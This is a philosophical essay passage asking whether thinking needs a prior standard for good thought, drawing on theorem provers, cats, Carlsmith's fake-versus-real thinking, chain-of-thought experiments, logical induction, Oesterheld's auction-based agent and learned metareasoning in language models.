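The fourth premise depends on a comparison with tools. Someone who eats with a fork expects it to work as a fork should. When people rely on their own checking of a proof, they are both the user and the tool. They can't consistently rely on the checking and also regard themselves as free to check badly, so they have to accept that they ought to check well or give up the conclusion they based on the checking.

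In this argument, the word "ought" has an unusually minimal meaning. An agent believes that it ought to do something if it has a kind of set point, a condition that it acts to bring about and maintain. People can justifiably believe that they have checked a proof only if they were trying to make certain things happen, such as reading the symbols correctly. This kind of "ought" need not be moral. For example, explaining why a chess player ought to move bishops diagonally requires no ethical theory.

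Someone could accept that their eyes and their past self had to work properly, and still deny that they are under any obligation now. A defender of the argument answers by imagining a chain of a hundred bureaucrats who keep a company's accounts. Each would somewhat like to falsify the records, but would much rather know how much money the company has. They all reason alike, and none of them knows their place in the chain. A bureaucrat who decides to falsify the records has reason to think that earlier ones did the same, which would make the figures already worthless, so each should keep honest records. This reasoning relies on the bureaucrats not knowing where they are in the chain, which real people often do know. It also seems a poor explanation of why mathematicians seldom commit fraud. A simpler one is that other people can check their proofs.

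Cats are a harder case because a cat finds its way around furniture, and seems to have a fairly accurate picture of the room, without worrying about what its eyes ought to do. A critic could say that the cat has implicit "oughts", but then we may be tempted to attribute them to rocks too. The defender replies that describing a rock as having a mind is pointless, whereas a cat would not steer by sight unless it trusted its sight in some sense. If we refuse to describe the cat in mental terms, we can't say it has beliefs about the room either. The defender also concedes that cats probably don't reflect on their beliefs, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them.

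A program that derives theorems from the axioms of arithmetic prints the same theorems whether or not anyone accepts an "ought", so its claims don't seem to depend on one. A defender of the view that claims do depend on "oughts" replies that the program makes no claims in the relevant sense, because it can't answer questions such as where its axioms came from. A mathematician who relies on the program does make claims, and has to accept "oughts" about choosing the right program, running it on working hardware and reading the output correctly.

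With cats and theorem provers excluded, critics suspect that the conclusion follows from the definition of a reasoner. If "reflective" and "reasonable" describe an agent that tries to keep its beliefs accurate, it is no surprise that such an agent thinks it should. The defender's best reply uses probability. Let $X$ be a claim and $R$ the event that the agent's own faculties report $X$. Suppose the agent is initially undecided, so $P(X)=0.5$, and thinks that its faculties would report $X$ whether or not it was true, so $P(R\mid X)=P(R\mid \text{not }X)=1$. Then

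$$P(X\mid R)=\frac{1\times 0.5}{1\times 0.5+1\times 0.5}=0.5.$$

The agent would be incoherent if it became certain of $X$ because of that report. Coherence therefore requires some trust in one's faculties, and coherence is a less questionable requirement than reflectiveness.

The calculation is correct, but it applies only to an agent that assigns probabilities to its own reports. A cat may have beliefs about the sofa but none about its own beliefs, and that doesn't make it incoherent. According to the calculation, the agent needs a belief about how reliable its faculties are, which is an "is" claim, like the belief that a method is right 80% of the time. Getting from there to an "ought" claim still depends on the comparison with tools.

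The argument is plausible for people who check proofs, but they are a small share of those who think. It also doesn't put the standard first. Its defender describes facts and "oughts" as a web in which each depends on others, though some "oughts" must come before any representation of facts or arise together with it. The defender's example is "organise!", since a world without maps can come to contain one only if part of it organises itself to represent the rest. It is hard to see who accepts that "ought", because no agent that could accept it exists yet.

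### Five cases

A process can conform to a rule without the rule guiding it. Water running down a hillside conforms to the rule "take a steep way down", but nobody made it for that purpose and it can't malfunction. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils conforms to a rule because a manufacturer built it to. If it fails to switch off, it is broken, but it does nothing about this. When a person notices that they have left a step out of a proof and goes back to add it, a rule guides them, in the sense that whether they have followed or broken it affects what they do next.

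A program that prints random well-formed sentences conforms to logic only by luck. If it draws from a list of a thousand sentences, it will print a particular valid three-line argument about once in a billion tries. Even then, the last line would have been just as likely after any other two lines. Under every theory discussed here, this program's output doesn't count as thinking.

A theorem prover conforms to logic because programmers built it to. Its steps depend on the form of its premises, much as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, so those who don't think inference requires conscious taking have some reason to say that the prover infers, provided its formulas mean anything to it. Boghossian has to deny this, because the prover can't become aware of why it moves from one line to the next. Oza treats logical dispositions as necessary for thinking but never claims they are sufficient,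 so the prover can have them without being a thinker. Logic doesn't guide a basic prover the way it guides a person repairing a proof, because if a fault corrupted the prover's version of modus ponens, it would keep applying the corrupted rule. If programmers add a checker that rejects invalid steps and makes the prover try again, then logic does guide the combined system, at least while the checker works.

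The lookup table is the most awkward case. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in an enormous stored list. A logical version would store the right conclusion for every set of premises. Twenty simple sentences yield 400 statements of the type "if p, then q" and about $10^{26}$ sequences of ten such statements, so nobody could build a table covering even these. In principle, though, it would give the same answers as a theorem prover. It would therefore conform to logic and have the same tendency to conform in new cases, as long as they were in the table.

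The table and the prover differ in how they would respond to interference. Changing one entry in the table changes one answer, while changing the prover's rule for conditionals changes every proof that uses it. The prover connects premises to conclusions through a common process, whereas the table only stores separate pairs. Oza could exclude the table by requiring a thinker to grasp connections between thoughts, but the test would then include the internal process, and a disposition to give logical answers would no longer be enough.

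A cat that sees a dog in the yard and takes another route seems to make one of Shea's steps, from "dog" to "danger". If the dog turns out to be a statue, the cat may use the yard again, so something like a norm of accuracy guides it. The cat probably fails Boghossian's test if taking requires potential awareness of reasons. It may or may not pass Oza's test, because Oza reserves "thinking" for judging and inferring with propositions, and whether cats represent propositions is disputed.

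A person's daydream might drift from a beach to sunburn, then to a doctor, and end with the realisation that they missed an appointment yesterday. The early steps look like the depressive's associations, but the last may be an inference. Junker thinks the mind regulates its own wandering, and cites Peter Carruthers's proposal that the mind checks passing associations for relevance to a person's goals and values and attends to the relevant ones. If Carruthers is right, the standard in a daydream is relevance, and the thought of sunburn can lead to the thought of a doctor without any logical connection between them.

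The theories give roughly these verdicts:

| Case | Taking condition | Inference without conscious taking | Disposition to logic | Accepts an "ought" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sentences | No | No | No | No |
| Theorem prover | No | Arguably | Has it, which may not be enough | No, but its users do |
| Lookup table | No | No | Has it, judged by its answers | No |
| Cat | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
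| Daydreaming person | At some steps | At more steps | Yes | When they reflect |

If thinking requires an explicit standard, then cats don't think and much daydreaming isn't thinking. Counting cats as thinkers means accepting an implicit standard, and excluding the theorem prover then takes further argument. None of the theories requires a thinker to have a general notion of good thought. Boghossian's comes closest, but it only requires the thinker to take particular premises to support a particular conclusion.

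### Better and worse thinking

Much of what people want from a notion of good thought has nothing to do with the line between thinking and non-thinking. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Fake thinking and real thinking* describes a difference within a single person's thought. It has five related dimensions, each of which Carlsmith introduces with a question:

- map or world: is the mind directed at an abstraction, or trying to see past its model to the thing itself?
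- hollow or solid: does the thinker secretly suspect that the concepts are empty, or expect them to refer to something real?
- rote or new: did the thinker work this out earlier, or is new processing taking place?
- soldier or scout: is the aim to defend a position chosen in advance, or to find out what is true?
- dry or visceral: does the subject feel abstract, or does it grip the thinker?

Competitive debating can be fake in most of these ways at once. Speakers race through prepared arguments, score a point for each one the other side leaves unanswered, and may hardly consider whether any of it is true. They are still thinking by Oza's test and perhaps by Boghossian's, since a debater can see that a premise supports a conclusion. So a process can qualify as thinking even if it falls well short of the standard that makes thinking worth doing.

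Fake thinking is sometimes fine. It is usually faster, and someone deciding whether to take a jacket has little reason to rethink how they make that decision. Real thinking is most useful when a question is important and one's current understanding of it may be wrong. This criterion resembles the value of computation, except that a person applies it by noticing how their thinking feels.

Readers have tried to reduce the five dimensions to one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Fake thinking and real thinking* proposed that fake thinking is syntactic, moving words around according to rules, and real thinking is semantic, building a model of what the words mean. The reply was that this captures one aspect, close to the contrasts between map and world and between rote and new. *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking* (johnswentworth, 2025) suggests that the single distinction, if there is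 one, is between thoughts that represent things in other worlds and those that represent things in the physical world. One commenter was not convinced, and mathematics also seems to be a counterexample, because someone can be completely absorbed in thinking about prime numbers but plan tomorrow's dinner on autopilot.

Someone who uses the five questions as a reminder has an explicit standard for thoughts. But they acquired that standard by looking back on a good deal of thinking, real and fake, so it can't have made that earlier thinking possible.

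### Changing the text between question and answer

Many recent language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece, write a long reasoning text before their final answer. This text often looks like the work of someone who follows rules, notices mistakes and goes back. *Not just map/territory* describes an evaluator who sees five lines of working and a correct final number in a model's answer to an arithmetic problem, and reports that the reasoning was sound. Anyone can check that the output contains five lines that read as working and ends with the right number. But the evaluator is also claiming that those lines describe the computation that produced the number, which is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

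One can get such evidence by interfering with the text, just as one could tell the lookup table from the theorem prover by changing a rule. Researchers did this in several ways in 2025, using models that are small by 2026 standards.

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma, He and colleagues tested a model that normally fills a marked section with reasoning before it writes a solution. They filled the section in advance with a short statement that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to the solution. On problems from an American school mathematics competition, with a limit of 700 tokens (words or parts of words), it scored 51.3% this way and 28.9% in its normal mode. The limit partly explains the difference, because it cut off the normal mode in the middle of long reasoning. The solutions also contained intermediate working. The experiment therefore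 shows that the model can often do without the section that looks like thinking, but not whether it can do without intermediate text.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. The model continues 100 times from the point where a sentence begins, and the paper compares the final answers when it writes that sentence with those when it writes one with a different meaning. In one problem, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first of those is a zero, so the correct answer is 19. The model was likely to answer 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and count from that, after which it tended to reach 19. Across problems, a few sentences had far more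 influence than the rest, typically ones that set out a plan or reversed an earlier step.

That is good evidence that some of the text has a causal effect, but it doesn't show that the effect depends on what the text means. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the resulting path. For some models, the researchers replaced the record with one unrelated to the maze. These models found correct paths about as often as models trained on the right records, and in some tests more often. Even the models trained on the right records sometimes produced an invalid search and then a correct path.

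A record of a different maze can't support a conclusion about this one, so the printed text doesn't supply premises, though it may contribute something else. The models may still compute the path internally by steps that depend on the maze, and those steps might pass some of the tests for inference that the printed text fails. These were also small models trained on a single task, so the result may not carry over to large models that learned from human writing.

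The base-16 problem is closer to ordinary reasoning because the sentence that changed the answer also gave a sensible way to find it. Someone who thinks inference doesn't require conscious taking might count this as inference if the model would also have dropped the plan once it stopped making sense. Boghossian would want more than the experiment can provide, because replacing the depressive's cheerful thought with a neutral one would also have a large effect on what comes next.

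## Learning from results which computations to trust

An agent might not need a standard for thoughts at the start if it can learn one. It could try several ways of thinking more or less at random, see how each turns out, and come to favour the ones that work. The ranking would then form after the first outputs, so the third premise would be false on its ambitious reading, which says that a ranking must exist before any output. Two mathematical theories, one about beliefs and one about decisions, describe reasoners that learn in roughly this way.

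### Prices for unproved statements

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The paper interprets each probability as a price. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.5, it will buy or sell shares in that statement for 50 cents each, and a share is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works out what follows from some axioms. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

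Suppose the reasoner kept paying 50 cents for shares that each pay a dollar if a particular remote decimal digit of π is a 7. A trading program could keep selling it these shares, one for each such digit. About one share in ten would pay out, so the program would make an average of 40 cents a share for ever. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the reasoner can prevent this only by moving its price towards 10 cents.

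Garrabrant and colleagues required only that the reasoner be computable and that efficient traders be unable to exploit it. They didn't have to add a rule that similar cases are good evidence, because that and many other properties of good reasoning follow from these requirements. For example, a logical inductor learns to forecast its own later probabilities in a way that satisfies a version of the reflection principle.

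But a logical inductor does not decide to think. Garrabrant and colleagues list as a drawback that it does not "think about what to think about". The theorem prover settles statements in its own order, whether or not they matter to anyone. The inductor also uses its resources inefficiently, and the theorems describe its behavior in the limit but give poor bounds on how long it takes to reach that behavior.

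### Promises and records

Logical induction partly inspired the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, which does cover decisions. In that theory, hypotheses recommend options and promise rewards. The agent also estimates each round's reward, which is between 0 and 1, and rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate.

Let $e_t$ be the agent's estimate in round $t$, $r_t$ the reward it gets, and $p_t$ what a hypothesis promises. One requirement is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

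$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\;\le\;0.$$

The other requirement is that the agent never stops testing a hypothesis it keeps rejecting, where a test is a round in which it does what the hypothesis recommends. If $M$ is the set of test rounds, the hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is

$$L_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-p_t).$$

The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without bound. It must apply this rule to every hypothesis in some class, typically all those that a program can compute within a certain time.

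Neither requirement achieves much alone. For example, an agent that always bets on digits of π can avoid overestimating by alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. Together, though, the requirements can determine how an agent behaves. Suppose every round offers a choice between a bet on a new remote digit and a sure payment that varies from round to round. One hypothesis always takes the payment and promises exactly that amount. Another always bets and promises slightly less than 0.5. Both keep their promises, at least on average, so the agent's estimate eventually has to be at least as high as either promise. Since the agent may not overestimate, it also has to earn that much. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the payment in nearly all rounds where the payment is above 0.5 and betting in nearly all the others. The agent therefore learns from the two hypotheses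 a policy that neither recommends.

### Six rounds with two hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by building one around an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited total, so even a hypothesis that has lost everything can eventually have enough wealth to be tried again.

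An example is the choice between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of a binary digit of π. There are two hypotheses. Bold always recommends the bet and promises 0.9, while Safe always recommends the sure 0.6 and promises 0.6. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and gets an allowance of 0.3/n after round n. The bets are on the 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th, 32nd and 64th binary digits after the point. These digits are easy to compute, but neither hypothesis computes them.

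| Round | Bold bids | Safe bids | The agent | Reward | Bold's wealth afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | bets, and the digit is 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | takes the payment | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | takes the payment | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | bets, and the digit is 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | bets, and the digit is 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
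| 6 | 0.24 | 0.60 | takes the payment | 0.6 | 0.29 |

Bold wins by luck in round 4, and the agent trusts it again in round 5. This is a mistake, but the agent has seen only two of Bold's bets, and one of them won. After round 5, Bold's record over its three tests is −0.9 + 0.1 − 0.9, or −1.7. It then can't outbid Safe again until round 20, when it has accumulated enough allowances. If it loses that bet too, it can't outbid Safe again until round 145.

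The agent averages 0.44 over the first five rounds, less than it would have earned by always taking the payment. By the end of round 19, its average is about 0.56. Bold's tests continue but become rare. If the digits behave like fair coin flips, each test reduces Bold's wealth by at least 0.1 on average, and Bold receives only about 5.3 in the first million rounds, including the 1 it starts with. It can therefore win at most about 53 of those auctions on average, and the agent's average reward approaches 0.6.

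The auction decides which hypothesis's recommendation to follow, but it doesn't decide what to think about, because the agent runs every active hypothesis in every round to find out how much reward each one predicts. The agent could come closer to choosing its thoughts if one of its options were "do this calculation, then act on the result", with the reward reduced to account for the resources the calculation used. It would then learn whether the calculation is worth doing. But Oesterheld and colleagues designed the agent to maximise only the current round's reward. If each step of thought were a separate round, the agent would have no reason to take a step that only increases later rewards, such as checking whether an exact calculation is feasible.

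Judging the hypotheses also takes more computing than running any one of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent that meets their requirements for all hypotheses computable within a given time limit must itself exceed that limit, assuming that it repeatedly has a real choice and an estimate below 1. If the agent stayed within the limit, one of the hypotheses would have time to compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never test that hypothesis, because it would never follow its recommendation. The extra computing can grow arbitrarily slowly, so this problem is much milder than the growth that Lin and colleagues found in optimal metareasoning.

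### What the agent has before it learns

The agent learns from results how much to trust Safe. It stores that trust as a number and checks it before each choice, so it ends up with something close to an explicit standard that it didn't have at the start. But three other things have to be in place already.

- The reward is an external standard. The environment or a designer supplies it, and it ranks what happens after a choice. A hypothesis that reaches good advice by silly reasoning does as well as one that reasons soundly.
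- The class of hypotheses is an implicit standard. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to the possibilities that a Bayesian agent is willing to consider at all. It could contain every program of up to 8 megabytes, or every neural network with three layers. Either choice favours the computations inside the class over those outside it, and the agent has no representation of why.
- The testing rule, which here includes the auction and the allowances, is an implicit standard too. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues mention, the tenth hypothesis on the list gets a hundredth of what the first one gets.

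None of these is an answer test. The agent only receives the reward, so it never has to recognise a correct digit. A logical inductor does depend on something like an answer test, because the theorem prover determines which shares pay out.

An agent can make its first choice without ranking its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest starting every hypothesis with no wealth. If the first allowance arrives only after the first round, every bid in that round is zero, and an arbitrary tie-break picks the winner. The ambitious reading of the third premise implies that such a choice is impossible. The allowances favour some hypotheses soon afterwards, so a defender of the premise can say that the agent was biased towards them all along. But this is a very thin notion of good thought, because the long-run guarantees would hold even if the list of hypotheses were shuffled.

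### Which thought earned the reward

The auction rewards a hypothesis as a whole. A person who thinks for an hour before a decision has many separate thoughts, and a good result doesn't show which of them helped. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a post in Demski's 2019 series *Partial Agency*, describes this as the problem of using feedback to improve a strategy with many interacting parts.

Suppose an agent always has the same two thoughts before it answers a question. One raises its chance of being right from 50% to 80%, and the other does nothing. Both come before a right answer 80% of the time, so the agent can't tell from these results which one helps. It could find out by sometimes leaving one out, but with twenty thoughts there are more than a million combinations to try.

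In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began working on programs that contained a market. Small rules that produced good outputs received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. This supports useful chains of steps, but also parasitic rules. In a program for planning savings, for example, a rule that only started the spreadsheet would collect part of the spreadsheet's earnings. Instead of paying individual rules, one group of researchers selected whole sets of rules by their overall performance. The auction treats hypotheses in much the same way, which avoids having to divide credit but makes it hard to improve one step at a time.

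When a company loses money, its managers can usually tell whether the cause was weak sales or high production costs, and which teams affect each. They can assign blame because they have a model of how the company's parts produce its profits. Demski thinks agents generally need such a model to learn how to act, because they see only the reward for what they did and have to estimate what they would have got otherwise. But building a good model already takes sophisticated thinking, so an agent seems to need valuable computations before it can learn which computations are valuable.

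Demski responds that prediction doesn't have this problem. Someone who forecasts rain finds out whether it rained, and so knows which way to correct the forecast without imagining what reward another forecast would have earned. An agent could therefore learn to predict first and then use its predictions to assign credit for everything else. If that is right, the agent has accuracy as a standard before it learns any preference among actions. The standard can be implicit in how the agent adjusts its predictions. Accuracy is also closer than reward to what the fourth premise requires, because it grades a belief, which is an output of thinking.

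Demski presents this as conjecture, and there are possible exceptions. Evolution improves organisms by their reproductive success without modelling anything, but it works by letting the failures die, so an animal can't use it to learn within its own lifetime. An agent can also give credit to everything it did before a reward. Useless steps will then gain credit by luck about as often as they lose it, and the errors cancel out over enough repetitions. *The Credit Assignment Problem* objects that this seems to require repeating the same situations many times, and that the universe might end first. The objection is fair if every situation has to recur exactly, but it seems too strong for an agent that treats similar situations alike.

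### Thought assessors

Animals learn within a lifetime, so their brains must assign credit somehow. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains how Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks they do it. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, including the cortex and striatum, and a mostly innate part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part reacts to things like pain, sweetness and looming predators. It has no concept of a colleague or a pension, so it can't evaluate thoughts about them directly.

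Byrnes proposes that learned circuits called thought assessors connect the two parts. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. Each learns to predict a particular innate reaction from what the person is thinking. One might predict tears, another goosebumps, and a third how good or bad things are overall. The innate part uses these predictions to keep a thought going or replace it with a new one. Suppose someone makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire and feels ashamed. The assessors adjust, and the next time this person thinks of giving a talk unprepared, the thought itself feels bad and they drop it.

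The assessors start out more or less random. If Byrnes is right, people begin to think without a working standard for thoughts and learn one from how their thoughts turn out. An external standard still comes first, because natural selection supplied the innate reactions that train the assessors. Most of these reactions concern food, danger and other people, but some reward play and exploration, and these may come closer to favouring thought for its own sake.

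Credit goes roughly to whatever the animal has in mind when the innate reaction arrives. This crude rule would often pick the wrong thought, and animals seem to inherit some corrections to it. Rats easily learn to fear a sound that precedes an electric shock and to avoid a taste that precedes nausea, but they don't easily learn to associate a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. They apparently have an innate bias about which kinds of cause go with which kinds of effect. This bias is another implicit standard, and it does part of what Demski thinks an agent needs a model to do.

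Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", though some evidence fits it. In songbirds, some neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, respond according to how closely a sung note matches the tutor's song. A young bird can teach itself by comparing its singing with a memory. When the bird sings to a mate, these error signals are much weaker. These findings are good evidence that a brain can produce teaching signals by internal comparison, but weaker evidence for assessors that grade thoughts in general, since copying a song is a narrow task with a stored example.

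### Questions that come up once

Even if all this works, the guarantees apply only in the long run, so they don't ensure good choices in decisions a person makes only a few times, such as choosing a career. An agent could choose the worst available option in each of its first million rounds and still satisfy both of Oesterheld and colleagues' requirements, provided it behaved well afterwards.

Many questions also provide no feedback. Someone who spends an afternoon wondering what a number is will not be rewarded for a correct answer. They may feel that they have understood, but an agent that learns from this feeling learns only which thoughts produce it. A teacher could judge the reasoning itself (process-level feedback), but the teacher would then need a standard for reasoning. If deciding to think about such questions requires a standard, it is hard to see how the thinker could have learned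 it from answering them.

One reply is that a familiar way of thinking can be applied to a new question. Each bet on π was about a different digit, but the agent still learned how far to trust Bold, because Bold gave the same kind of advice each time. A person who has chosen a career only once may have made hundreds of other decisions by listing pros and cons, asking friends or going with a hunch, and may have a fair idea of how well each method works.

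This reply also covers questions whose answers the reasoner can't yet compute. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received claims without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy has verified enough of them, he begins to trust the rest, including those whose proofs would be too long for him to check. The corresponding theorem applies to any list of provable statements that a program can generate efficiently. The reasoner's probability for the $n$-th statement on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even if the theorem prover won't prove that statement until much later.

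Philosophers get some of this kind of feedback. Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system, and anyone who had relied on an assumption like Frege's could learn from it. Philosophers can practise on questions where mistakes eventually come to light, then apply the same habits to questions where mistakes don't.

The theorem, however, assumes that every statement on the list has a proof. A trader who buys underpriced shares in these statements makes a profit because the theorem prover eventually confirms them. If a whole class of questions never gets settled, nothing corrects a reasoner who carries over the wrong habits. Suppose one hypothesis recommends looking for counterexamples in every subject, and another recommends looking for them in mathematics but going with first impressions in philosophy. If all the feedback comes from mathematics, the two will have equally good records. In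 the auction, the winner would then depend on starting wealth, allowances and the tie-break, which were all fixed before the agent had thought about anything. A person would probably choose the first hypothesis because it is simpler. They may have learned to prefer simple methods because those methods succeeded in other subjects, but no result has tested whether that preference carries over to philosophy.

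## How trained systems decide when and how long to reason

Engineers face a version of this difficulty when they build systems that choose their own computations. They usually train a system on questions with known answers, but people then use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. One can ask what selects such a system's computations, where the standard for selecting them came from, and what the system does when it has no way to check its answer.

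### Learning the weights of a formula

Frederick Callaway, Sayan Gul and colleagues introduced Bayesian metalevel policy search in *Learning to select computations*. The method estimates the value of a computation from the lower and upper limits on its benefit, together with two other quantities:

$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(c,b)=w_1\,\text{VOI}_1(c,b)+w_2\,\text{VPI}(b)+w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(c,b)-w_4\,\text{cost}(c).$$

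Here $\text{VOI}_1$ is the one-step benefit before subtracting costs, $\text{VPI}$ is the benefit of perfect information about everything, and $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the benefit of perfect information about only what the computation bears on. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations.

In the tornado example, evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate a badly hit one costs 20. The manager initially gives each city a 10% chance of serious damage, so staying put has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5%, where staying costs the same as evacuating, so the one-step benefit of a simulation is zero. But two reassuring simulations lower the chance to about 3.3%, which makes the pair worth about 0.29, and knowing the city's exact risk would be worth about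 0.66. With a weight of 0.6 on the one-step benefit and 0.4 on $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$, the method values the first simulation at about 0.27, so the manager doesn't give up on it.

The method finds good weights by testing each set on a thousand or more simulated decisions and using the average score to choose which set to try next.

*Learning to select computations* tests the method on three problems. One is deciding when to stop gathering evidence and predict which of two outcomes will happen. The method came within 5.2% of the best possible score at every penalty for computation. It also beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36% wherever the best policy made more than one observation. In another problem, the agent could simulate up to five options before choosing one. The method averaged 0.654, against 0.660 for the best possible policy, 0.60 for the one-step rule and 0.20 for thinking as long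 as the rules allowed. A standard deep-learning method averaged 0.58 despite training on more than five times as many decisions. In the last problem, planning a route through a branching tree of rewards, the method earned 0.392 per step and the one-step rule earned 0.307.

The method led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the tornado simulations equally among the cities, even after a generous deduction for the time spent choosing which simulation to run. The scenario is hypothetical, and it suits the method because each choice took a few milliseconds, while each simulation would take between 15 minutes and 16 hours.

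The designers supplied nearly all of the standard. They specified the payoffs and the probabilities that each computation would change the agent's beliefs in a given way, and training only adjusted the weights. The method doesn't need to check whether the agent's answers are right, because training credits the agent with the utility it *expects* when it stops, given its beliefs. This works if the agent's model of its own computations is exact, an assumption that *Learning to select computations* lists as a limitation. If real tornado simulations were less reliable than they are in the model, training would count false reassurance as a success.

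### Value of computation as a training reward

A language model doesn't have a short list of computations with known effects. It writes one token after another, and each token can affect the next. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, put the value of computation into the reward they used for training. If $x$ is a question, $y$ its known answer and $z$ the model's reasoning text, the reward is

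$$R=\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z).$$

The difference between the logarithms measures how much the reasoning raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The last term penalizes length, where $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The model writes four reasoning texts for each question. The researchers keep those with above-average rewards for that question, train the model on them, and repeat the process five times.

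Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, and two reasoning texts of 60 and 100 tokens each raise it to 0.9. The gain is the natural logarithm of 4.5, or about 1.5, and subtracting a penalty of 0.1 per token leaves rewards of −4.5 and −8.5. Both are negative, so under the value-of-computation formula the model should answer immediately. But if these are the only texts, training keeps the shorter one because its reward is above their average. The probability of answering correctly without reasoning is the same for every text on a given question, so it doesn't affect which text training prefers. The procedure therefore teaches the model which reasoning to prefer, and compares reasoning with an immediate answer only if one of the texts is nearly empty.

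De Sabbata and colleagues trained two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on science, commonsense, mathematics and logic questions. They compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on any reasoning that reaches the right answer, regardless of length. The smaller model scored 50.1% using an average of 171 tokens with their method, and 47.4% using 223 with STaR. The larger model scored 63.5% using 146 tokens with their method, and 61.9% using 215 with STaR. For both models, only the reduction in tokens exceeds the margin of error.

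A model that chooses when to think should shorten its reasoning most on easy questions. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning. After their training, the smaller model's reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% after STaR training. For the larger model, the figure was 36% with either method. The reward therefore shortened the larger model's reasoning without making the model more selective.

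In this case the designers set the standard by choosing the reward and supplying the right answers. After training, the model no longer has those answers and applies the habits it has learned to any question, including "What is a number?" Designers could train it on such questions too by choosing some text as the target answer. The reward would then be higher for reasoning that made that text more likely.

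### Learning when to stop

Later researchers have trained models more directly to decide when to stop. Several work with latent reasoning, in which a model performs extra steps on its internal states without writing them out as text. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) gives such a model a small component that chooses at each step whether to continue or stop. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for using fewer steps while keeping its accuracy.

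*SLPO* (2026) uses the known answer more thoroughly. During training, the model reasons to several lengths, and a checker tests whether it would answer correctly at each one. The stopping component learns to stop at lengths that lead to a correct answer. For example, if the model would be right after three steps but wrong after six, training favours stopping at three. After training, the model has to estimate from its internal state whether it has reached such a point.

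*DeepJEPA* (2026) applies the idea to a world model, a program that predicts how a situation will develop so that a planner can compare actions. The program may revise each prediction up to four times. A revision's value is in theory how much it helps the planner, but the training signal is how much it reduces the prediction's error. The designers can measure that error because they have a record of what happened next.

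Like the feedback on forecasts in Demski's proposal, this signal rewards accuracy even when it isn't useful. A robot that will turn left whatever happens gains nothing by improving its prediction of the road on the right, yet that improvement could earn a high grade in training.

In all these systems, the model stays the same and extra computation improves its output. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) considers a more ambitious step, asking when a new family of hypotheses is worth adding. The benefit comes over all the remaining rounds, so the same expansion can be worthwhile early on and wasteful near the end. Cao Cao's advisers faced a similar decision about whether to look for a third method, but they couldn't tell what kind of method they would get.

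### Models that set their own effort

Commercial language models now adjust their own reasoning too. *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, describes thinking as optional. On each request, the model assesses how complex the input is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. A simple factual question may get an immediate reply, while a difficult programming error leads to longer reasoning.

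Developers can cap the total length of the output and choose one of five effort levels, but they can't set a budget for the thinking alone. At the lowest level the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at the default level it almost always thinks. At the top two levels it always thinks and decides only how much. The lack of a separate thinking budget is recent. According to Amazon Web Services, older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 require a manual thinking budget, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview reject one.

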